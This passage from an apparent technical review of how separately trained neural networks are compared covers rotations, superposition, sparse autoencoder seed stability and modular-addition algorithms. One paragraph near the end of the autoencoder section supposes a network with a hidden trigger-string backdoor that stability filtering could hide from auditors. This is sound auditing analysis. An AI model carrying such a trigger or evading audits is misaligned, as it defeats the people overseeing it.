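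Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which rotation does not affect, did not remove the outliers. To test whether limited numerical precision caused them, Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as ordinary ones, and the kurtosis of their residual streams stayed near 3. The outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers used for computation when all the layers shared one rotation, but almost vanished when each layer had its own.

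The researchers were left suspecting Adam, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), but did not claim to have proved it. Adam scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained the same model of 12 million parameters twice on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps are proportional to the gradient in any rotated coordinates. The excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause, at least for small models.

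Adam applies the same update rule to every coordinate, so training with it is still equally likely to produce any reordered copy of a network. It can, however, be more likely to produce some rotated copies than others. The axes of two Adam-trained streams may therefore correspond once they are put in the right order, but this has to be tested empirically.

### Nine language models and one dictionary

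*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, makes the boldest claim for the rotation view. It claims that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual-stream coordinates that differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. The main evidence comes from nine public versions of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed. Pythia-70m is a language model with 71 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 coordinates. McCann also trained toy transformers with about 104,000 parameters to track brackets in a sequence.

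The test uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. McCann trained one on the residual stream of the first Pythia model and applied it without changes to the activations of the other eight at seven places in the network. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for output no better than the average activation, and negative for anything worse. Averaged over the other models, the scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, and every place from the third layer onwards had a negative score. McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair of models at each place, used it to rotate the second model's activations, and ran the same SAE again. The scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

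The fitted rotations were large. The size of a rotation R is usually measured by ‖R − I‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between its entries and those of the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place. For a random rotation of 512 coordinates, this should be close to √(2 × 512), or 32.00, and McCann measured 31.99 on average. The fitted rotations' eigenvalues, which describe the angles through which they turn, were also distributed like those of random rotations.

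But neither test can distinguish a random rotation from a random reordering. A random reordering of 512 coordinates has an expected distance of about 31.97, and its eigenvalue angles are also spread almost evenly. A more useful comparison is with the reordering closest to each fitted rotation, which McCann found at a distance of 29.6. That distance implies that the matched entries of the rotation matrix average about 0.14, whereas in a true reordering they would be 1. McCann attributes even this small resemblance to the search for the best match. So if the models' axes have anything in common, it is too little for reordering alone to align them.

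The claim of uniform randomness is harder to accept, because Procrustes fills some directions with noise. In the toy model, the fitted rotation between two checkpoints of a single training run was at a distance of 10.4 from the identity at the input and only about 3 near the output. The input combines nine meaningful tokens with six position signals, so its activations can vary in at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. Randomly rotating the other 49 would by itself produce a distance of √98, or about 9.9. Much of the apparent rotation at the input may therefore be unrelated to what the network learned. The same may be true of low-variance directions in Pythia, although probably to a lesser degree in the middle layers. In an accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann names the claim about randomness as the one that most needs outside scrutiny.

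### How much the rotation recovers

High reconstruction scores do not necessarily mean that two networks share features. In the toy model, McCann also gave the SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. This noise contains none of the network's features, yet the SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of its variance. The scores for other seeds after rotation were only slightly higher, at 0.976 to 0.990. McCann cites the baseline to show how badly the unrotated transfer fails, since even noise scores higher than another seed. But the baseline also makes a high score after rotation weak evidence of shared features. Procrustes alignment brings the directions of greatest variance together, and an SAE with eight times as many dictionary entries as dimensions can then reconstruct most of its input. McCann reports no such baseline for Pythia.

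The dictionaries raise another difficulty. McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and, without applying any rotation, compared the direction of every dictionary entry with its best match in another model's dictionary. The cosine between them averaged 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. An SAE rebuilds activations by adding up its dictionary directions, so if one model's activations are a randomly rotated version of another's, its dictionary should be rotated too. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among the 4,096 entries of such a dictionary has a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann argues that the dictionary directions agree while the part of the SAE that reads the activations works in a rotated frame, but this does not explain how unrotated directions could rebuild rotated activations.

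A simpler explanation is that the SAEs all started from the same random dictionary and changed little in training. The paper does not state how they were initialised, but it reports that the Pythia activations came from 256 sequences of 256 tokens. That is about 16 tokens per dictionary entry, which is very little data for learning a dictionary. If the SAEs did stay close to a shared starting dictionary, the agreement at 0.9 reflects that dictionary and is little evidence about either language model. Training the SAEs from different random starts and comparing them before and after the rotation would show whether this explanation is right.

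Firing patterns are more informative, because they show whether a feature is active on the same text in both models. McCann ran one SAE on both models' activations and correlated how strongly each feature fired. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. It raised the share of features with a correlation above 0.5 from at most 8 per cent to between 15 and 51 per cent, depending on the layer. The rotation evidently recovers something that the two models share, but even in the best layer, about half of the features fell short of 0.5, which is a lenient threshold.

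McCann describes the difference that a rotation can't capture as a small residual, but the toy model suggests that it matters. Five of the toy networks shared frozen input and output weights, which should make them easier to align. McCann tried to bring the weights of four of these networks as close as possible to the fifth by reordering heads and neurons, rotating within heads and rotating the residual stream. This method could align a network with itself almost perfectly, but large differences remained between any two networks. Some of these differences may be unimportant, since two of the eight heads did almost nothing and training wouldn't necessarily make their weights agree.

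The parts also behaved differently. McCann removed ten components one at a time and compared the resulting damage in two aligned networks. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, although the networks' outputs were nearly identical. McCann also found that the rotation that best aligned the activations differed from the one that best aligned the weights. If the networks were rotated copies of each other, a single rotation would align both. In these toy networks, then, similar activations come from weights that divide the computation differently among the components.

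McCann suggests using the rotation for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Unrotated steering vectors from one Pythia model disturbed other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did the original's. Rotating the vectors first should fix this, but the accompanying post lists that as a prediction, not a result. According to the post, the rotation account would be falsified if rotation failed to improve SAE transfer for a pair of models with more than ten billion parameters. That would be a weak test, since a rotation fitted to the data will nearly always beat no alignment.

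### Averaging transformers after a rotation

Zhang and colleagues tested rotations in model merging by aligning the query, key, value and output matrices within each attention head before averaging the weights. Most of their language experiments merged models fine-tuned from the same parent, which already share coordinates, so there was little to align. For RoBERTa, plain averaging gave almost identical scores with and without the rotation. For the larger DeBERTa, one score on unfamiliar data rose from 10.8 to 23.3. When they merged two pretrained image transformers, the rotation raised the accuracy of the plain average from 7.6 to 10.2 per cent on a ten-class task, where guessing would give 10 per cent. With the best merging method they tried, accuracy rose only from 32.1 to 32.5 per cent. The rotations leave the residual stream in its original coordinates, which may explain why they help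 so little when models don't share coordinates.

Theus and colleagues also rotated the residual stream, and reordered the neurons and heads, in small transformers trained from different seeds. They measured the loss barrier described in the previous section.

| Alignment before averaging | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching, with a rotation of the stream | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
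| Trained matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained matching, with a rotation of the stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the coordinates of the residual stream can be rotated or only reordered. These networks were trained with Adam, so a privileged basis could have formed, but reordering was still not enough. Together with McCann's comparison, this suggests that the axes of separately trained streams do not correspond in any useful way.

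Trained matching starts from the result of weight matching and then adjusts it to reduce the loss of the averaged network. A rotation of 256 coordinates has 32,640 free angles, so training may find a rotation that reduces this loss without pairing features correctly. The zeros in the table are therefore weaker evidence that the features match. Ito and colleagues found that wide networks can be averaged without any matching, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting a low barrier.

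Two further results suggest that the alignment is more than an artefact of this training. When training started from weight matching, the barrier disappeared after one or two passes through the data, but without that start a barrier remained after 15. The training also left the pairing of neurons and heads essentially unchanged and made only modest corrections to the rotation, mostly of less than 45 degrees. Weight matching, which uses no data, had therefore already found most of the map. That map was a large rotation, with angles spread almost evenly around the circle, as in McCann's activations.

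The same approach can connect networks of different widths. A rectangular matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 places the smaller residual stream inside the larger one without changing lengths or angles. Theus and colleagues used this to align image transformers with 256 and 512 coordinates. The loss rose for mixtures close to the smaller network but stayed low for those closer to the larger one. A reviewer comparing a model with a wider successor would need a map of this kind.

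After the stream is rotated, each neuron must still be matched to a single neuron in the other network. When Theus and colleagues let a neuron match a weighted blend of several instead, the averaged network often improved, but the realigned network no longer computed exactly its original function. Blends may fit better because single neurons are the wrong units to compare, which would be true if each neuron carried a mixture of features.

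## The view that the same features are mixed differently across neurons

Single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One neuron in an image classifier may respond to both parts of cats and parts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons and each neuron carries a mixture. The overlap does little harm because most features are absent most of the time. Few photographs show both a cat and a car, for example, so those two features rarely interfere with each other. If the hypothesis is right, two networks could learn exactly the same features and still have no matching neurons, because each could mix the features differently.

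Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, give a formal definition. Let z be a list of n feature values and y the activations of m neurons. The network is in superposition if

y = Az, with m < n.

Row i of the matrix A holds the weights neuron i uses to mix the features, and column j is the direction in activation space that represents feature j. There are more columns than dimensions, so the columns cannot all be perpendicular, and the features interfere with each other to some degree. Two networks that mix the same features differently have activations y₁ = A₁z and y₂ = A₂z.

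### Six features in three neurons

A small example, adapted from *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025), shows how complete the mismatch can be. Six features share three neurons in each network, and exactly one feature is present at a time, with a value of 1. In network 1, neurons a, b and c carry the feature pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). In network 2, neurons d, e and f carry (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 1). Each neuron's activation rises for one feature of its pair and falls for the other.

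| Feature present | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Within each network, every feature produces a different pattern, so the pattern in either network is enough to identify the feature without error. But neuron a has a correlation of 0.5 with d, 0.5 with f and 0 with e, and each of the other neurons likewise has a correlation of 0.5 with two neurons in the other network and 0 with the third. Two different one-to-one matchings tie for the highest average correlation, which is only 0.5. Subtracting one matched neuron's activation from the other's leaves a signal with as much variance as either neuron's activation.

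The best rotation of the coordinates raises the average correlation only to 0.67, because no rotation can change the angle between two directions. Features 1 and 2 point in opposite directions in network 1 but are perpendicular in network 2. Even an unrestricted weighted blend of a, b and c explains just half of the variance of d.

A non-linear step that separates each neuron's positive values from its negative values does solve the problem. Each network then yields six quantities, one per feature, and the two sets match perfectly. Real networks mix far more features in less regular ways, so researchers have to learn the separation from data.

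### What determines the best possible match

Longon and colleagues derive the general rule. They score two networks by the average correlation between neurons under the best one-to-one matching. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that each neuron's weights are scaled to a total length of 1. The correlation between neuron i of network 1 and neuron j of network 2 is then the sum of the products of their weights, which is entry (i, j) of the matrix

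G = A₁A₂ᵀ.

The best score is the solution of the assignment problem for G. The feature values have dropped out of the formula, so the score depends entirely on how the two networks mix their features. It equals 1 only if the two networks have the same sets of neuron weights, up to order and sign. (These sets are the rows of A here and the columns in the paper's notation. A neuron with all its signs flipped has a correlation of −1, so it counts as a match only if one ignores the sign.)

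In their first example, every neuron of network 1 carries a single feature, while a neuron of network 2 mixes three features equally. When the mixed neuron's weights are scaled to length 1, each weight is 1/√3. Its correlation with the pure neuron for any one of the three features is therefore 1/√3, or about 0.58. With n features in the mixture, the correlation is 1/√n, which is about 0.32 for ten features. The mixed neuron is equally similar to all of its pure counterparts, so the choice of which one to match it with is arbitrary.

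In their second example, the shifted pairing, one network groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. Any two matched neurons share at most one feature, so with equal weights their correlation is at most 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 0.5.

Correlations of this size are typical of real networks. The matched neurons in *REPAIR* had correlations of about 0.4, which is roughly what the formula gives when one neuron carries one feature and the other mixes six. But neurons that carry partly different features would produce the same correlation, so the correlation alone is not enough to show that superposition is the cause.

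### When the features can be recovered

Compression usually destroys information, since infinitely many lists z give the same y. But results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, show that the original features can still be recovered if only a few are active at once and the mixing gives different sparse combinations of features clearly different activations. Longon and colleagues conclude that if both networks meet these conditions and an exact recovery method is available, the recovered features of the two networks match perfectly up to order and sign.

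The number of neurons this takes grows slowly with the total number of features, n. For random mixtures, Liu and colleagues give it as proportional to k·ln(n/k), where k is the number of features active at once. With 10 active features, k·ln(n/k) is about 69 when n is 10,000 and about 115 when n is a million.

Standard compressed sensing assumes that A is known, but someone studying a trained network knows only y and must infer both the features and the mixture from it, which is harder. In simulations with known features, Liu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained only on the activations restored most of the agreement that superposition had hidden, as long as the networks had enough neurons for recovery. Autoencoders trained with access to the true features did somewhat better.

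### Toy networks and image classifiers

Longon and colleagues tested whether separate training produces different mixtures, using small networks that had to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then reconstruct them. Each feature was present 10 per cent of the time, and errors on the most important feature counted about nine times as much as errors on the least important. They trained two networks of each size from different seeds. The weights of such a network show directly which features it represents and which neurons carry them. The two networks mixed the features they had in common differently. Almost every neuron's weights for those features had a correlation below 0.5 with those of its best match in the other network.

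They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 64 entries on each network and matched those entries instead of the neurons. The match improved greatly with 16 and 32 neurons, approaching 1 with 32, but got worse with 8. The researchers suspect that the two smallest networks had few features in common because each had room for only some of the 64. If so, correctly separating the mixtures revealed a real difference between the networks that a better matching method could not remove.

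Longon and colleagues repeated the test on two kinds of image classifier trained on ImageNet, again with two seeds each. In the vision transformer, matching improved at a middle layer and improved more at a deep one. In ResNet50, it improved at the deep layer but fell at the middle layer. They suggest that deeper layers hold more complex and rarer features, which are well suited to superposition. In their view, the middle layer of ResNet50 holds simpler features that are already fairly separate, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefit. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody knows the true features of these networks. They also acknowledge that the autoencoders may have constructed new representations instead of undoing superposition.

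A second test fits the hypothesis less well. The researchers used linear regression, which allows any weighted blend, to predict one network from the other. Autoencoder entries from the first network generally predicted the second network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did, as the hypothesis implies. But if both autoencoders had recovered the same features, the entries of one should have predicted the entries of the other best. Instead, entries predicted entries less well than neurons predicted neurons in every case except the toy networks with 32 neurons. The researchers attribute this to the combined errors of the two autoencoders.

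Liu and colleagues found a similar improvement for pairs of pretrained image models, including DINO and CLIP. For most pairs and layers, one model's autoencoder entries predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they trained each pair's autoencoders jointly to reconstruct both models' activations from a shared set of entries, so some of the improvement may come from that training. They also showed that superposition lowers representational similarity measures such as CKA.

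### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the features without knowing the mixture. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector y into a long list of non-negative values, most of them zero:

ẑ = σ(W_enc·y + b_enc).

The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of fixed directions, one for each entry of the list:

ŷ = W_dec·ẑ + b_dec.

If training works well, the columns of W_dec approximate the columns of A, and ẑ approximates z. Training minimises the squared difference between y and ŷ while keeping ẑ sparse. Older SAEs use ReLU for σ and add a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of ẑ, called an L1 penalty. TopK SAEs have no penalty and instead keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. The researcher chooses the number of entries, called the width of the dictionary, and training does not show how many features the network has.

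The entries of an SAE have no natural order, for the same reason that neurons have none. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compare two SAEs by computing the cosine between each decoder direction of one and each decoder direction of the other, then finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine. They do the same for the encoder directions. They count a feature as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosines are at least 0.7.

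In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions have a cosine near zero, so a cosine of 0.7 is well beyond chance. But it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and if both directions have length 1, the difference between them has a length of √(2 − 1.4), or about 0.77. Two features that count as shared in this sense may therefore be different features.

### Two dictionaries for one network

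The main objection to relying on SAEs is that two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of the same language model, using the same text in the same order, so that only the SAEs' random initial weights differed. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared only about 30 per cent of their features. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs with 32,768 entries shared 42 per cent.

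Both SAEs came from the same network, with the same mixture A and the same features z, so they would have agreed if they had recovered the true features. A reviewer who counted every unmatched feature as a difference between two models would wrongly conclude that about 70 per cent of Llama's features had changed.

Adding more runs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs of the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test of how well it predicts the feature's activity. Its assigned partner responded to fragments inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.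 Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Agreement between dictionaries can also be misleading when they start from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the company's public Gemma Scope collection had the same initialisation seed, and they suspect this explains another group's success in matching features across layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that shared initialisation also explains why archetypal SAEs, which tie their dictionary directions to examples in the data, had seemed to solve the problem of seed dependence. These cases strengthen the suspicion, raised in the previous section, that McCann's dictionaries agreed so closely because they started from the same weights.

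### Which dictionaries are steadier

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the 30 per cent figure describes one type of SAE at one size. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with L1 penalties than with TopK, with smaller dictionaries, and with longer training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effect of SAE type more precisely. They trained many SAEs, 96 of them in the main experiment, with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2, and checked how often each feature reappeared with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if in at most 5 per cent.

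| Type of SAE | Active entries per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained at several values of k at once) | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |

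The most stable type reconstructs the activations least accurately, but accuracy does not fully explain the differences in stability. The second and third rows have almost the same explained variance, yet the L1 dictionary is clearly more stable, although it needs almost three times as many active entries. For TopK SAEs, the unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

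The value of k can matter even more. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 entries on Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each setting. The share of features with a counterpart in both other runs was 64 per cent at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and only 3.4 per cent at k = 256. Most entries hardly ever fired at k = 256, but even among the rest, only about 16 per cent were stable.

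Dictionary size also affects how consistently SAEs find the same features, and very small dictionaries can be very consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that five SAEs with 15 entries each matched on 93.3 per cent of their features.

Agreement on 15 features is weak evidence about a model that may have many thousands. A larger dictionary may also contain more reproducible features, even if they make up a smaller share of it. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their features, or about 39,000, which is more than a dictionary of 32,768 entries could hold.

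### Is there a true list of features to find?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose a theory in which a true list of features exists even though SAEs vary in what they find. They assume that a model's representations are sparse mixtures of a fixed set of "atomic" features, with at most K active at a time, and that the inputs cover the combinations of features thoroughly. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe the same representations exactly with fewer active features per input, and that a dictionary with fewer entries must sometimes use at least twice as many active features.

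Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The researchers prove what they call the recovery principle for such SAEs. With a suitable sparsity setting, an SAE with m entries recovers every feature that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. As m grows, the SAE should recover more features without losing the earlier ones. In their experiments on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, about 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had counterparts in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries.

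The theory also suggests why a small dictionary can mix different concepts in one entry. One entry in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The dictionary of 131,072 entries had separate features for these.

The proofs guarantee much less than the experiments show. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width. For a width of 4,096, that is some constant multiple of 64, but in the experiments about 2,900 directions in dictionaries of that size had counterparts in all the larger ones. The theorem also applies only to dictionaries that have the right sparsity and come close to the lowest possible error, and training may not find one. The theory has not yet been tested in the same way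 on the residual streams of language models, which the researchers name as a natural next step.

### What the unmatched features contain

Seed dependence is less damaging than the percentages suggest if the features that fail to reappear matter little to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Removing unstable features from the reconstruction did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their rarity. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their automatically generated descriptions, but only 11.3 per cent of those for stable features.

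They also propose a geometric explanation, in which different runs find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. To show this can happen, they generated artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the remaining 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the plane itself was recoverable. Many different sets of directions can describe a plane equally well, so the seed determines which set a run finds.

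In GPT-2, the unstable features likewise lay in a region that was similar from run to run, which suggests comparing whole regions where single features have no counterparts. But we can learn little about any particular feature from finding the same region in two runs, because the region was large. Its effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the full space's, so a random direction would already have roughly 60 per cent of its squared length inside it.

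The evidence is better for the stable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so stability reflects something the trained network learned. Lim and colleagues found that stable features also fired on the same tokens as their counterparts, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had correlations of 0.03 or less.

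Two features can point in the same direction and still affect the model's output differently. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He removed a feature's contribution from one layer and recorded how the model's output changed. He then did the same with the matched feature from an SAE trained with a different seed and compared the two changes. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width. No pair passed when he shuffled the matches.

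Part of the reason is that a cosine of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. Let c be the cosine between two decoder directions, ρ the agreement between the features' activity across tokens (also a cosine), and r the ratio of their overall strengths. Li shows that the relative squared difference between their contributions to the layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

The best possible value of r is cρ, which leaves an error of 1 − (cρ)². For this error to be at most 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51 at the layer, even if the two features fire in perfect agreement. In Li's experiments, this layer comparison predicted whether a pair would pass the output test, and the prediction was wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs on the first set of test images. Subtracting features therefore takes a much closer match than studies of seed stability usually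 require.

### When the networks differ as well

All of these tests trained both SAEs on the same activations. Two independently trained networks have different activation spaces, possibly with different numbers of dimensions, so the cosine between their dictionary directions is meaningless unless the spaces are aligned first. Researchers can instead match features by how strongly they fire on the same texts.

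Peng and colleagues did this for embedding models from the Gemini and Nemotron families, which represent a text with 3,072 and 4,096 numbers respectively. With dictionaries of 131,072 entries, they found about 11,000 matching features at a correlation of 0.7, or 8 per cent of each dictionary, and 27,000 at a correlation of 0.5, or 21 per cent. The matches include features for topics as specific as trigonometric half-angle identities and the plant genus *Astragalus*. Such specific matches are unlikely to be accidental, so the two companies' models do have some features in common.

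The unmatched majority is much harder to interpret. One model may lack the feature, its SAE may have missed it, or the two SAEs may have divided the same region differently. The text used to train the SAEs also affects which features match. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model with different collections of text, the dictionaries shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. A low match between two networks can therefore occur whether they hold identical features in superposition or represent different things.

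Training several SAEs on each network would help separate these cases. If a feature reappears in nearly every run on one network and in no run on the other, the seed probably doesn't explain its absence. This multiplies the compute needed, although Lim and colleagues show that six simple statistics from a single run predict fairly well which features will be stable. The best single predictor was how closely other features in the same dictionary surround a feature's direction, and features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. Crosscoders avoid the need to match two dictionaries by learning one for both networks at once.

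Keeping only the stable features can mislead anyone auditing a model. If one network has learned to behave badly whenever a rare string of characters appears, the feature that detects the string would seldom fire and would respond to a superficial pattern, like the features that SAEs most often fail to find again. A filter for stability could remove it from the comparison even though it was the most important difference between the two networks.

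## The view that the networks really compute in different ways

Reordering, rotating and unmixing can match up two networks only if both contain the same parts. Separate training runs may instead produce networks that compute the same answers in different ways. The clearest evidence for this comes from networks small enough for researchers to work out the whole algorithm.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

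In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition with a modulus of 59. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 gives 1.

The researchers found two main algorithms. Both start by placing the numbers at equal intervals around a circle, so the number a has the coordinates (cos 30°a, sin 30°a). They differ in how they combine two points.

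The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. A network has only the coordinates to work with, and cos(A + B) equals cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B, so it has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. Attention makes this possible. Each candidate answer c then receives the score

cos(30°·(a + b − c)),

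which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which takes no multiplication. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°. Each answer c has a line of its own, at an angle of 15°·c, so the network only needs to find the line on which the midpoint lies. Since the midpoint can be on either side of the centre, this requires an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute. The score is

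|cos(15°·(a − b))| · cos(30°·(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the Pizza algorithm less reliable for some pairs than for others:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score of right answer | Pizza score of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

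In the last two rows, the numbers are directly opposite each other, so both midpoints are at the centre and every candidate answer scores zero. Real networks get around this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, while a Clock network with three was always right. The algorithm can also be identified from the outputs. For each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the outputs, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

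According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the two algorithms diverge after the attention step, where no change of coordinates can make them match. Both 0 + 1 and 6 + 7 equal 1, so the Clock algorithm produces the same point for both. The Pizza algorithm produces (0.93, 0.25) for the first and (−0.93, −0.25) for the second. A linear map takes opposite points to opposite points, so no reordering, rotation or weighted blend can turn these midpoints into the Clock's single point. Adding more circles would not help, because a midpoint is always the sum of one part that depends on a and another that depends on b, and over all pairs of numbers cos(30°·(a + b)) has zero correlation with any such sum. A diff could therefore match the two networks' input circles perfectly and fail one step later. The networks become similar again after the Pizza network's ReLU layer, where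 the extra factor is the main remaining difference.

Which algorithm a network learns depends more on its settings than on its seed. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to normal and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks that learned Pizza, at weaker attention, and networks that learned Clock, at stronger attention. The boundary was higher for wider networks. Two networks trained with the same settings should therefore usually learn the same algorithm, unless the settings are near the boundary. Some networks may also use both algorithms, each on different circles.

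Many networks fitted neither description. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but in Zhong and colleagues' experiments only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and at most 12 per cent of the deeper ones passed their test for it. The test was strict, so some networks that failed it may have had imperfect circles. But in some networks the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

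### One family of solutions, different members

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks that differ only in their seed, on tasks that extend modular addition to other mathematical groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set, subject to a few conditions. One of the groups they used is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other.

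Their proposed algorithm relies on what mathematicians call a representation of a group, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. (This is a different meaning from a network's internal representation of its inputs.) The algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
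3. Score each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the member that undoes c.

For the right answer, the product in the third step is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices rotate a circle.

The group of 120 rearrangements has six basic representations that a network could use, apart from a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. The simplest assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, and another uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, 7 neurons used the simplest representation, 119 used the one with 4 × 4 matrices, and 2 never fired.

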